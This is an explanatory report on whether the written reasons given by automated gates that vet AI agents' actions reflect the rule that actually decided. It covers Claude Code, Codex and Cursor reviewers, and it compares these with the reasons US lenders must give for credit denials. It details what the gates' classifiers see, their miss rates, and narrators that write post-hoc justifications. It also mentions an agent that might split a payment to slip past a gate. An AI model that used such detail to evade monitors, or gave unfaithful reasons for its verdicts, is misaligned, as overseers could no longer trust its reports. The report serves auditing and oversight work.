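# Whether the stated reasons for automated oversight decisions reflect the rule that decided

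## What a verdict, a decision rule and a stated reason are

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and make payments on someone's behalf. A gate is an automated system that examines an action the agent proposes before it is carried out, and allows it, denies it or passes it to a person. Many gates also give a short written reason for the decision. Agents, users and auditors act on this reason, so it matters whether it produced the decision or is only consistent with it.

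Gates of this kind are already widely used. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of the company's coding agent on its main individual and team subscriptions have run behind one by default since August 2026. Previously, users reviewed each action by hand and approved 97% of the requests, many of them probably by reflex. OpenAI has a similar gate for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside the company. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the gate, which approved 713 and denied 7.

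### Verdicts and the rules behind them

A verdict is the gate's decision on one action. Some gates can also issue a warning, as in the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's open standard for such checks. Not every block is a verdict. Claude Code also blocks an action when its classifier, the model that judges the action, returns no usable answer, and Anthropic gives these blocks a different notice from denials. The gate in OpenAI's *Auto-review* likewise treats timeouts separately from denials. A message that named a danger in such a case would be false whatever the action was, because nothing had judged the action.

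The decision rule is whatever actually turns a case into a verdict. It may be a scoring formula, a trained model, coded instructions or a mixture. The written policy is the text of the rules the gate is supposed to apply. The two can closely match. The gate built in *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) applies coded rules in a fixed order of strength. It denies an action if any prohibition matches. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The same request under the same version of the rules always yields the same verdict and reasons.

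In Claude Code, the gap between the written policy and the rule that decides is wider. The policy is prose, such as a sentence about which servers a company trusts, and a language model reads it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two passes. The first answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the flagged actions and can clear them. The written policy is one input to this process, and nobody can tell from it alone how the model will apply it in a given case.

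The narrative is the free-text justification that comes with a verdict, and a stated reason is a factor that the narrative gives as a ground for that verdict. Sometimes the component that decides also writes the narrative. In Codex, for example, a second agent judges the request and returns a rationale. In other systems, a separate language model, the narrator, writes the narrative. Some systems have no narrative. *Struct Diagnostics*, a reference page for programmers who use a policy engine, defines the "reason" for a decision as the list of policies that contributed to it.

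### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Models differ widely in how they handle money. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid a second time for the same data in nine cases out of nine, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers therefore has good reason to add a gate that checks payments before they go through.

The company and payment gate in this example are invented, but the factors the gate checks are realistic. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks the size of each transaction and can require review of a first payment. The invented gate adds 30 points for a new payee, 25 for an amount above $5,000, 20 for a payment outside working hours and 15 for a missing purchase order. It denies any payment that scores 50 or more and allows the rest. The company's written policy contains the same points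 and threshold.

At 23:00 the agent proposes to pay $3,200 to a new payee, without a purchase order. The payment scores 30 + 20 + 15 = 65, and the gate denies it. A narrator then adds the explanation "an unusually large amount and a missing purchase order".

| Factor | Points if present | This payment | Points scored | Score without the factor | Verdict without the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
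| New payee | 30 | yes | 30 | 35 | allow |
| Amount above $5,000 | 25 | no, $3,200 | 0 | 65 | deny |
| Outside working hours | 20 | yes, 23:00 | 20 | 45 | allow |
| Missing purchase order | 15 | yes | 15 | 50 | deny |

The amount added nothing to the score. The missing purchase order added 15 points, but the verdict would have been the same with an order attached, because the payment would still have scored 50. The payment would have gone through if either the new payee or the late hour had been absent, but the narrative mentions neither.

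The narrator's text is a post-hoc rationalization, a justification composed after the verdict that names grounds which did not produce it. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. Nor does it cover every account written after the verdict, since the text would have been accurate if the narrator had copied its grounds from the points. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that a reader of decision records cannot tell an accurate late account from a rationalization. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines two coding agents that both report having resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The reports are worded identically, but one is a true account and the other is a gloss to head off questions.

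### Who reads the text, and what they do with it

The agent is usually the first to read the stated reason for a denial. Codex and Claude Code both return the denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. This depends on the text identifying what the agent needs to change. A purchasing agent that trusts the narrative it receives will attach a purchase order and try again, and the gate will deny the payment at 50 points. The agent may split the sum into two payments of $1,600, each of which scores 65. Waiting until morning would have lowered the score to 45, but the agent cannot learn this from the text. Both coding gates stop after three denials in a row, so a misleading reason can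 quickly use up the agent's attempts.

Users read the stated reason to decide whether to overrule the gate or adjust it. OpenAI lets them approve one retry of the exact action. Anthropic suggests a different remedy for each kind of block: list the destination as trusted, add a standing exception, or state the intention in the next message. A wrong reason can lead users to change the wrong thing. If the stated reasons keep citing large amounts, the company's finance staff may raise the limit from $5,000 to $10,000. Payments like the one at 23:00 will still fail, and every payment between the two limits will score 25 points lower than before.

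When a gate escalates an action, a human reviewer uses the text to decide where to look. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' gate shows reviewers whether a piece of evidence is missing, stale, unsigned or contradictory. A reviewer given the purchasing narrative would start with the invoice total and might never ask who the new payee is, which is the obvious question if someone is trying to divert the money.

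An auditor reads many verdicts at once, after they are made. The design in *Think Before You Act* (2026) keeps an append-only log for this purpose, with the intended action, the rules the agent retrieved and its reasoning about them. Auditors look for improper grounds, among other things, and a false stated reason can hide them completely. Suppose the purchasing gate gave its 30 points to payees with foreign names instead of new payees. The stated reason about the amount and the purchase order could stay the same, and a tally of the stated reasons for a thousand denials would not reveal the bias.

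The unpaid supplier has the least access to the gate and depends most on the stated reason. Perhaps it is an old supplier that changed its bank account, so the payee record wrongly marks it as new. The record needs correcting, but the supplier has heard only about the amount and the purchase order, so it sends proof that $3,200 is an ordinary invoice. The company accepts the proof, and the gate denies the payment again. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that nobody can meaningfully review, contest or sanction a government action that they cannot understand or attribute.

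### Correct, convincing, complete, faithful

A verdict is correct if it agrees with the written policy. Its text is convincing if it makes the verdict look right to a reader, complete if it covers everything the policy requires for the case, and faithful if it accurately describes what produced the verdict. These four properties are easy to confuse. For each one, the purchasing gate can supply a case that has that property and none of the others.

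| Invented case | Correct | Convincing | Complete | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate denies the $3,200 payment at 65 points. The text names the currency, though the company always pays in dollars. | yes | no | no | no |
| A software fault denies a daytime payment of $4,900 to a known payee with a purchase order. The text names an unusually large amount. | no | yes | no | no |
| An old blocklist denies a payment that scores 45. The text goes through all four factors, with the right points and the right total. | no | no | yes | no |
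| A fault denies every payee with an apostrophe in its name. The text reports exactly that. | no | no | no | yes |

The terms "plausibility" and "faithfulness" come from research on explaining what language models do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is close to a narrator: a text generator that learns from human explanations will produce sentences people find natural, but these may not describe the model's decision. They consider a convincing but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting the explanation,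 since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. The fact that an auditor finds a narrative convincing is therefore no evidence that it is faithful.

A sound argument for the verdict also does not show that the stated reason reflects the rule that decided. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. If a blocklist caused the denial of the $3,200 payment, a narrator could still apply the written policy correctly and name the new payee, the late hour and the missing order. That explanation would pass on the other three questions but misreport why the payment was denied.

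Correct verdicts often come with incomplete grounds. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models cases to decide under written rules and compared their reasoning with the grounds each case required. On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had gaps or inconsistencies in their grounds, ranging from 24.8% to 76.7% across the models. In one example, two answers correctly rejected a claim. The first relied on a missed deadline, although the claimant had a valid waiver. The second recognized the waiver and rejected the claim because the policy did not cover the loss. The average may not carry over to larger models, since the six were fairly small open-weight ones and the larger model in each family did better. It also depends on automatic grading, which agreed with human reviewers on 84.2% of a sample. The benchmark measures only whether the grounds are complete, so a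 model could state every required ground and still have decided on a different one.

A system can also identify a danger correctly and still make the wrong decision. In a simulated shop's back office, *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) found agents that correctly recognized a customer's fraud but chose the wrong administrative response. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own gate, which let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions that it should have stopped. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. An overseer who graded only the description of the danger would have passed these cases.

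Brandes makes nearly the same distinctions for decision records, calling correctness "merits" and faithfulness "fidelity", and adds a weaker property, conformance, which means that the record has the required form. Software can check conformance, but in Brandes's trial it accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all empty, and it will also accept a false record with every field filled in. Establishing fidelity requires information from outside the record.

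Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness also comes in degrees. The purchasing narrative is wrong about the amount and only partly right about the purchase order, which raised the score but did not decide the case. Whether the part about the purchase order counts as faithful depends on what a stated reason is taken to mean, and formal tests of faithfulness have to define this first. These tests do not yet agree with one another, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes their validation as an open problem.

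Lumbroso notes experiments in which models' stated reasoning left out what had driven their answers, and asks that any consequential decision come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. For the payment at 23:00, a faithful text could add that the gate would have allowed it during working hours. A narrator can invent such a condition as easily as it invents a reason, but anyone with access to the gate can test this one by submitting the same payment at 10:00 and seeing whether it goes through.

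## Finding out how the verdict and its text were produced

Before testing a stated reason, an auditor should trace how the case led to the verdict and how the text was then produced. In the purchasing example, the payment's details were converted to points, which added up to 65 and led to a denial. If the narrator received only the payment and the word "deny", it had to guess which details had counted, whereas it could have copied the points if they had been in its input.

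Except by luck, a component can accurately report only the information it received. Gates handle this in five main ways, and many combine several.

### A rule engine that reports the matched rule

A verdict and its text are easiest to trace when no language model helps produce them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called AgenticRei that first reduces the proposed action to a subject, an action and a resource, such as a payments agent, "execute payment" and a particular transaction. A logic engine then looks up the rules that cover this combination and returns permit, prohibit or default-deny. Ordinary software either lets the action run or sends back a structured message about the violation. The audit record holds the matched rule and a hash of the policy, which identifies the version in force.

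The message can accurately name the rule, because the engine reached the verdict by matching it. But the message cannot show that the facts were right. If the first step misclassifies a small transaction as high-value, the engine will correctly name the high-value rule as the reason for the denial, even though the denial was a mistake. The rule's name may also leave out part of the reasoning. For example, AgenticRei can apply a single ban on reading protected health information to every type of record that a separate classification lists as such. An auditor would need that classification as well to see why the ban covers a genetic test result.

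AgenticRei returns default-deny when no rule permits the action, when the engine fails, or when it runs out of time. A message that described all of these as policy violations would be false for the failures and timeouts. The record also keeps the names of the attributes but not their values. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full requires the request data too.

When several rules match, VeriWeave Govern, the gate built by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, applies its fixed order of strength. In one test case, an agent proposed sending secret information to an outside destination. A prohibition and a review rule both matched, the gate denied the action, and the record listed both rules. Only the prohibition decided the case, since the gate would have denied the action without the review rule. An auditor therefore has to know whether such a list contains every rule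 that matched or only those that settled the verdict.

Even a rule engine can contain a trained part. VeriWeave Govern scores each piece of evidence with a small statistical model that weighs six features, including the source's authority and whether the evidence is current and signed. The gate accepts evidence that reaches a threshold, 0.76 in the reported tests. Suppose a required change ticket scores 0.74, and the gate sends the action to a person and gives "outdated" as the reason. That reason covers only one feature in a weighted sum, and another may have lowered the score more.

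A stated reason can also be faithful when people would reject the verdict. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the gate on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. The gate sent 30 actions to review that both human annotators would have allowed. The records could still correctly list the rules the gate applied in all 30 cases, because the disagreement was about how strict those rules should be.

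### A trained classifier with a separate narrator

A conventional trained classifier has no written rule that could be given as the reason for its verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers collect thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe under a policy, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart without being given the policy. Operators still have good reason to use such classifiers. They are fast and cheap to run, and OpenAI found that those trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its newer model, which takes the policy as input.

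The classifier produces only a label or a score, so another component has to write any reasons. If that component receives the case, the verdict and the written policy, it can accurately identify which clauses fit the case. But it has no information about what determined the classifier's output, and the classifier never received those clauses.

The typical failure is a narrative that cites the best-fitting policy clause instead of the rule that decided. Suppose the people who labeled past payments tended to mark foreign names as suspicious. The classifier may have learned that pattern, while the narrator, working from the policy, cites a missing purchase order. Giving the narrator the classifier's score would not help much, because a score of 0.91 shows how suspicious the classifier rated the payment, but not why. An attribution, a set of numbers that divides the score among the input factors,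 would give the narrator something to report, but the narrative could be no more accurate than those numbers.

The makers of the coding gates in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor do not describe using a separate model to explain verdicts. An operator could add one to any of them by passing each verdict to a chatbot, so it is still worth asking whether one was added. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues designed their gate so that nobody would need a language model to reconstruct a decision afterwards.

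### A language model that reasons and then decides

gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content as input. The model first writes a chain of thought, meaning its reasoning in words, and then gives a decision. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt oss safeguard* shows how one piece of software turns this into a verdict and an explanation. It instructs the model to end its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", reads the verdict from that word and stores the whole reply as the explanation. If it finds no verdict, it rejects the content and records a parsing failure. The same model thus writes both parts, and the reasoning comes first.

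The reasoning can influence the verdict because the model writes the reasoning first and has it in its input when it writes the verdict. This order does not show that the reasoning did influence the verdict, since the model may have favored one verdict from the start and written reasoning that led to it.

OpenAI says developers can review gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions, but its account of the training gives limited support for this. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the approach, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The published tests of gpt-oss-safeguard also score its labels. A model could do well in both the training and the tests even if its reasoning had no effect on its labels.

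Some failures of this arrangement are obvious to anyone who reads the whole reply, such as when the reasoning points to "SAFE" but the reply ends with "VIOLATION". Reading will not reveal a failure in which the reasoning applies the policy well but something else decided the case.

### A language model that decides and then explains

When a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict. The explanation may still be accurate, since the model still has the same case in its input. But the model is supporting a verdict it has already given, and it would probably have supported the opposite one just as readily.

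*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes a simulation in which the agreement between verdicts and reasons was plainly manufactured. Groups of agents, all running on a small open-weight model, either escalated security alerts to a person or dismissed them. The prompt asked for an answer and then a reason of at most one short sentence.

The software drew the action at random, using slightly sharpened versions of the probabilities the model assigned to the two options, rather than simply following the written answer. If the model gave dismissal a probability of 60%, sharpening raised this to 64%, which left a 36% chance of escalation. The model would probably have written "dismiss" and a reason for dismissing, so an escalation would contradict its text. When the action contradicted the text, the software discarded the reason. If other agents were due to read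 the reason, the software had the model write a new one to fit the action.

Some runs included planted agents that always dismissed alerts. The figures below cover the decisions of all the other agents.

| | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Action contradicted the original reason | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a new reason to fit the action | 11.0% | 0% |
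| Decision left without a reason | 16.2% | 3.3% |

With reasons visible, 83.8% of decisions came with a text, and about one in eight of those texts was a replacement. A reader who compared the texts with the actions would have found no contradictions, because the software had removed them all. Magistrali and Shani themselves call the replacements post hoc justifications. The empty entries were at least a sign that something had gone wrong. That sign was absent from a separate set of control runs, where the procedure left no reason missing.

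These rates should not be applied to commercial gates. Most of the mismatch comes from drawing the action separately from the written answer, which a gate that acts on the model's own answer would avoid. But any gate whose software requests new text whenever the old text disagrees with the verdict will create artificial agreement in the same way.

Codex and Cursor may also belong under this heading, but their makers don't make clear whether the verdict or the rationale is written first. OpenAI describes the Codex reviewer as an agent that "decides whether the action should run and returns a rationale", so one component does both. Trębacz and colleagues report that in April 2026 the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Such a model reasons privately before it answers, so the rationale may be a full or partial summary of that reasoning, or it may be newly written. The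 reviewer's code is public, and Codex keeps transcripts of its sessions by default, so an auditor can investigate further.

The order of fields in a record does not reliably show the order in which they were written. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), an independent guide, lists the reviewer's output as a status, a risk level, a rating of the user's authorization and a free-text rationale. Software can put such fields in any order. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes a sample log that shows a language model's check as "met=true", followed by a reason that cites an email generated at 08:24:37. An auditor can look up the email, but cannot tell from the log whether the model wrote the reason before or after the result.

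The two ratings in the Codex record are more useful than its layout. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. An auditor can check whether each verdict is consistent with its ratings, although the same model produces both and could adjust the ratings to match the verdict.

The rationale field holds only what the reviewer wrote, so the independent guide overstates its value when it recommends the field to incident investigators as a record of why the reviewer permitted or blocked an action. In the guide's sample record, a command adds an account to an administrators' group. The reviewer rightly warns of extra privileges but objects to a change in `/etc/passwd`, although Linux stores group membership in `/etc/group`.

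Cursor, another coding tool, has a gate called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a small model that can open files before judging an action, since a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents. When the model blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent. Gomes and McPeak do not say whether the model writes the explanation before or after its verdict.

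They ran the same cases repeatedly to find unstable verdicts. If a case came out as six allows and four blocks, they usually blamed an underspecified policy or prompt. An explanation for any one of those four blocks would be incomplete, even if it sounded sensible, because the same facts led to an allow in the other six runs. The tests they describe cover the verdicts and the context the model gathered, but not the accuracy of its explanations.

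### A quick check followed by slower reasoning

Claude Code's auto mode decides most actions without producing reasoning. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out a fixed order of checks, with some exceptions for sensitive files and commands. The user's allow, ask and deny rules come first. Read-only actions and edits in the working directory then go through automatically. Everything else goes to the classifier. Its reasoning pass has the same input as the yes-or-no pass before it, except for a final instruction to reason carefully.

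Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions. The first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced this to 0.4%. If nearly all the actions were harmless, the classifier allowed about 9,150 with a one-word verdict, allowed about 810 after reasoning, and blocked about 40. Any explanation of one of those 9,150 verdicts would have to be invented, because the classifier wrote no reasoning for them.

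This matters to an auditor looking for actions the gate should have stopped. On the small set of dangerous actions mentioned earlier, the first pass alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, so more than half of the misses had been through the second pass. An auditor could read the reasoning for those misses if the operator kept it, but there was no reasoning to read for the rest.

The text that accompanies a block has changed. According to Claude Code Internals, an unofficial description of an earlier version, the second pass reasoned at length, gave its verdict and then wrote a one-sentence reason. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, the agent has received only the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", which is accurate but gives no grounds for the decision.

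Some notices instead carry a label such as "[Data Exfiltration]", which Anthropic describes as the name of the rule the classifier matched. A language model, not a rule engine, does the matching, under instructions to check the block rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. VeriWeave Govern fixes its order in code, whereas a language model can misapply a rule or check the rules out of order and still return a valid label. Users can print the rule's full wording to check whether it fits the action.

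The classifier's input limits what any reason could be based on. The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's messages or the results of its commands. Claude Code adds a few facts, such as whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work, and users can attach notes to results. Without such a note, a reason that cited the contents of a file the agent had read could not have come from the classifier's input. The same reason could be genuine in Codex, whose reviewer receives command outputs.

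A stated reason may also belong to an earlier request. When a command requests network access, Claude Code reuses the classifier's previous verdict on the same host and port instead of having the classifier evaluate the new request. If the classifier evaluated the earlier request and denied it, the denial lasts until the end of the turn in an interactive session and until the end of the run in an unattended one.

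OpenAI uses a staged process for content about biology and self-harm. Small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed list of categories. Safety Reasoner's text can explain how it classified the content, but not why the small classifiers selected it.

Staging also complicates tests that change one detail of a case. Suppose an auditor attaches a purchase order to a denied payment and the gate then allows it. The purchase order may have altered the slow step's reasoning, or the quick check may have cleared the payment before the slow step ran.

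### What to ask the operator

The makers' accounts settle some of these points for each gate and leave others for the operator.

| Gate | What decides | What supplies the reason | When the reason arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei | Logic engine | Software, from the matched rule | The match produces the verdict |
| VeriWeave Govern | Coded rules, with a trained score for evidence | The same code | With the verdict |
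| gpt-oss-safeguard | Language model | The same model | Before the verdict |
| Claude Code | User rules, then a classifier in two passes | Usually a fixed phrase, sometimes a rule label | The phrase follows the verdict; Anthropic does not give the order for labels |
| Codex | Reviewer agent | The same agent | Not stated |
| Cursor | Classifier agent | The same agent | Not stated |

An auditor can put the following questions to the operator of any gate, starting with a single denial.

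- **What settled this case?** If it was a timeout or an unreadable reply, there is no judgment to explain. If it was a reused verdict, the auditor needs the original request. If it was a quick check without reasoning, only changes to the case itself can show what mattered.
- **Which component wrote the text, and what did it receive?** If software copied the text from a matched rule, the auditor can concentrate on the facts fed into the rule. If a separate narrator wrote it, every stated reason is a guess until tests on the deciding component support it. Running the narrator again would test only the narrator.
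- **Did the component write the text before or after the verdict?** If before, the auditor can alter the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes. If after, altering the text cannot change the verdict, so the auditor has to vary the case. If there was also private reasoning, the auditor should ask to see it alongside the text.
- **Does anything discard, shorten or rewrite the text?** If so, agreement between text and verdict is no evidence of faithfulness. The auditor should ask for the original drafts and for the rate of replacement, as Magistrali and Shani reported it.
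- **Does the same case always get the same verdict?** If not, one changed verdict after one changed detail proves little. The auditor has to run both versions many times and compare how often the gate denies each.
- **What did the gate keep?** With the input values, the policy version and the model version, the auditor can try to reproduce the decision. With only the names of the inputs, as in AgenticRei, the auditor can confirm which rule matched but not that it should have.

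The answers have to describe the system as it was on the date of the verdict, because these systems change. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a note from the programmers who first added the reviewer to Codex, states that the gate approved an action only if its risk score was below 80. A faithful reason for a denial at that time might have had to mention the score. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but some sessions use another model, so two denials on the same day may come from different models. An operator who is unsure of an answer can often settle it by providing the code and the complete, unedited output for one denial.

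## How lenders choose the reasons for a credit denial

An auditor who can see every point a gate awarded still has to decide which points count as the reasons for its decision. US lenders have faced this problem since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, to require them to give reasons for credit denials. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, has administered since 2011. These rules cover many situations that also arise in gates, such as staged decisions and standard phrases, and they leave lenders a surprising amount of choice.

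### What a denial notice must contain

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the text of the rule, gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A denial notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal reasons for the denial. A lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score, because those statements could apply to every applicant it turned down and don't explain a particular denial.

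The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may list only factors that the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one of those reasons, the lender has to disclose "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

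The purchasing gate's narrative would fail this standard twice, because it named the amount and left out the new payee.

Many lenders combine a score with a human judgment. Under the commentary, the reasons for a denial must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score alone led to the denial, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used some of the same factors. If the score fell in a gray band, where it neither approves nor denies the application, and an officer then denied it, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that fact.

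Two further rules stop lenders from substituting a reason that is easier to give. A lender that had enough information to decide when it denied credit cannot give an incomplete application as the reason. It also cannot rely on the explanation that came with a credit score it obtained from elsewhere. Another law requires lenders to pass on the key factors that lowered such a score, but under the commentary, these factors do not count as reasons for the denial. They explain the score, which may have been only one input to the lender's decision.

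### Why the law asks for reasons

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace several purposes in the law's history. The first is to discourage discrimination. Congress expected that lenders who had to give reasons for a denial would be less likely to deny people because of their race or sex. This works only if the stated reasons are accurate, since a lender free to invent them could discriminate and give a harmless reason instead.

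The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short and help them find errors in their records. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 passage on what applicants could usefully learn, for example that they had moved to the area too recently, had just changed jobs or were already overextended.

These purposes can require different reasons. To deter discrimination, the notice has to reveal what the lender relied on, including anything the applicant could never change. To teach applicants, it should emphasize what they could improve. The most useful reason for finding errors is one based on a record that might be wrong, even if it looks ordinary. Regulation B does not rank the three purposes, and a short notice may not serve all of them.

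### What the notice may leave out

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The lender therefore need not say whether a value was too high or too low, how much it mattered, or what value would have been good enough. Nor does the lender have to give the condition that would have reversed the decision, which Lumbroso wants stated for any consequential decision.

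The rule does not require a specific number of reasons or a single method for choosing them, although the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

Leaving out whether a factor was too high or too low is usually harmless, because most people can guess that "delinquency" means too much of it. But a learned model can use a factor in a way few people would guess. If it counts a 24-year credit history against an applicant, and the stated reason is only "length of credit history", the applicant will probably conclude that the lender has the wrong file. One of the simulated applicants discussed below would be in this position.

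### Standard phrases

With reason codes, lenders don't have to write each denial notice from scratch, which most would find impractical. A reason code is a standard phrase linked to a scored factor, and software can print it whenever that factor is among the principal reasons. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample forms, one of which has a checklist of 23 phrases, including "Length of employment" and "Unable to verify income", and a space for other reasons.

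The appendix warns lenders not to tick the closest reason on the list when the factor they used is missing from it. In its example, a lender that considers only bank references and ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references". Writing "insufficient credit references" would lead the applicant to collect references that the lender ignores.

The same problem arises with credit utilization, the share of available credit a person is using. It is a common factor in credit scores, but the checklist has no phrase for it. The nearest is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Someone with a high income and credit cards near their limits could see that this was untrue and not know what the lender meant.

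Lenders still have an incentive to stay close to the list. Under the appendix, proper use of the forms counts as compliance with the duty to give reasons, whereas a lender that writes its own phrases has to be confident that they satisfy that duty. The forms were designed around the factors that lenders most commonly consider, so they probably fit worst when a model uses unusual data.

### Two permitted methods, two different lists

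For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the principal reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and selects the factors with the largest shortfalls. The average is taken over either applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

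In an invented scorecard, more points are better and the pass mark is 175. An applicant scores 90, and the lender denies the loan.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 40 |
| Delinquency | 30 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
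| Recent inquiries | 25 | 40 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 180 | 90 | 190 | 100 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects delinquency and utilization, and the second selects length of credit history and utilization. Regulation B permits both lists, and the lender computes both from the score that decided the case. The lists differ because, in this example, the people who barely pass have shorter credit histories than most applicants but have paid their bills more reliably. The applicant's late payments therefore stand out more in a comparison with that group, and the short history stands out more in a comparison with all applicants.

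The choice could matter a great deal to the applicant. Suppose the late payment on file belongs to someone else with a similar name. An applicant who received the first notice would have a reason to check for the error, while one who received the second might conclude that they should wait a few years.

The number of reasons also matters, because with three or four, both methods select the same factors and differ only in their order. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not determine which list is better, because a factor's place among the principal reasons depends on the method. Delinquency, for example, comes first under one method and third under the other.

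Still, the lender cannot list whichever reasons it likes. Recent inquiries have the smallest shortfall under both methods, so a two-reason notice that included them would be wrong under either method. An auditor with the points and the averages could find this mistake in a few minutes.

Neither list shows what would have secured the loan. Reaching the near-passing average on both delinquency and utilization would raise the applicant's total only to 145, and reaching the average of all applicants on history and utilization would raise it to 160. In the purchasing example, by contrast, changing either the payee or the hour would have changed the verdict. Principal reasons are the largest parts of a shortfall, but changing them may not reverse the decision.

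### When a learned model produces the score

A traditional scorecard is additive, meaning that the points for one factor do not depend on the others, so a lender can calculate the shortfall on each factor by subtraction. In a learned model, high credit utilization might lower the score only slightly for someone with a long credit history but a great deal for someone with a short one. Part of the score then depends on the combination of the two factors, and the lender has to decide how to divide that part between them before it can rank the factors.

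Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo propose a method for choosing the reasons for a denial in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. The lender first picks a reference, an applicant profile that the model would approve. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the factors. The score is usually expressed as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, so a higher score means a greater risk of default.

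For two factors, the share of the first is:

E₁ = ½ × { [f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)] }

Here f is the model's log-odds, D₁ and D₂ are the declined applicant's values for the two factors, and A₁ and A₂ are the reference's values. The first bracket is the effect of the first factor when the second factor stays at the declined applicant's value. The second bracket is the same effect when the second factor stays at the reference's value. The method averages the two effects.

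With more factors, the method averages over every order in which one could switch them from the reference's values to the applicant's. This is a version of the Shapley value, a 1953 method for dividing a game's gains among its players. The credit version is called baseline Shapley because it uses a fixed reference profile. The shares always add up to the full difference in score, and the lender only needs to run the model on mixtures of the two profiles, which takes eight runs for three factors.

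In an additive model the two brackets are equal, and the method reduces to subtraction. A lender that averaged the results over applicants just above the pass mark would get the first set of shortfalls in the scorecard example. The method therefore extends the older practice and is contentious only when factors interact.

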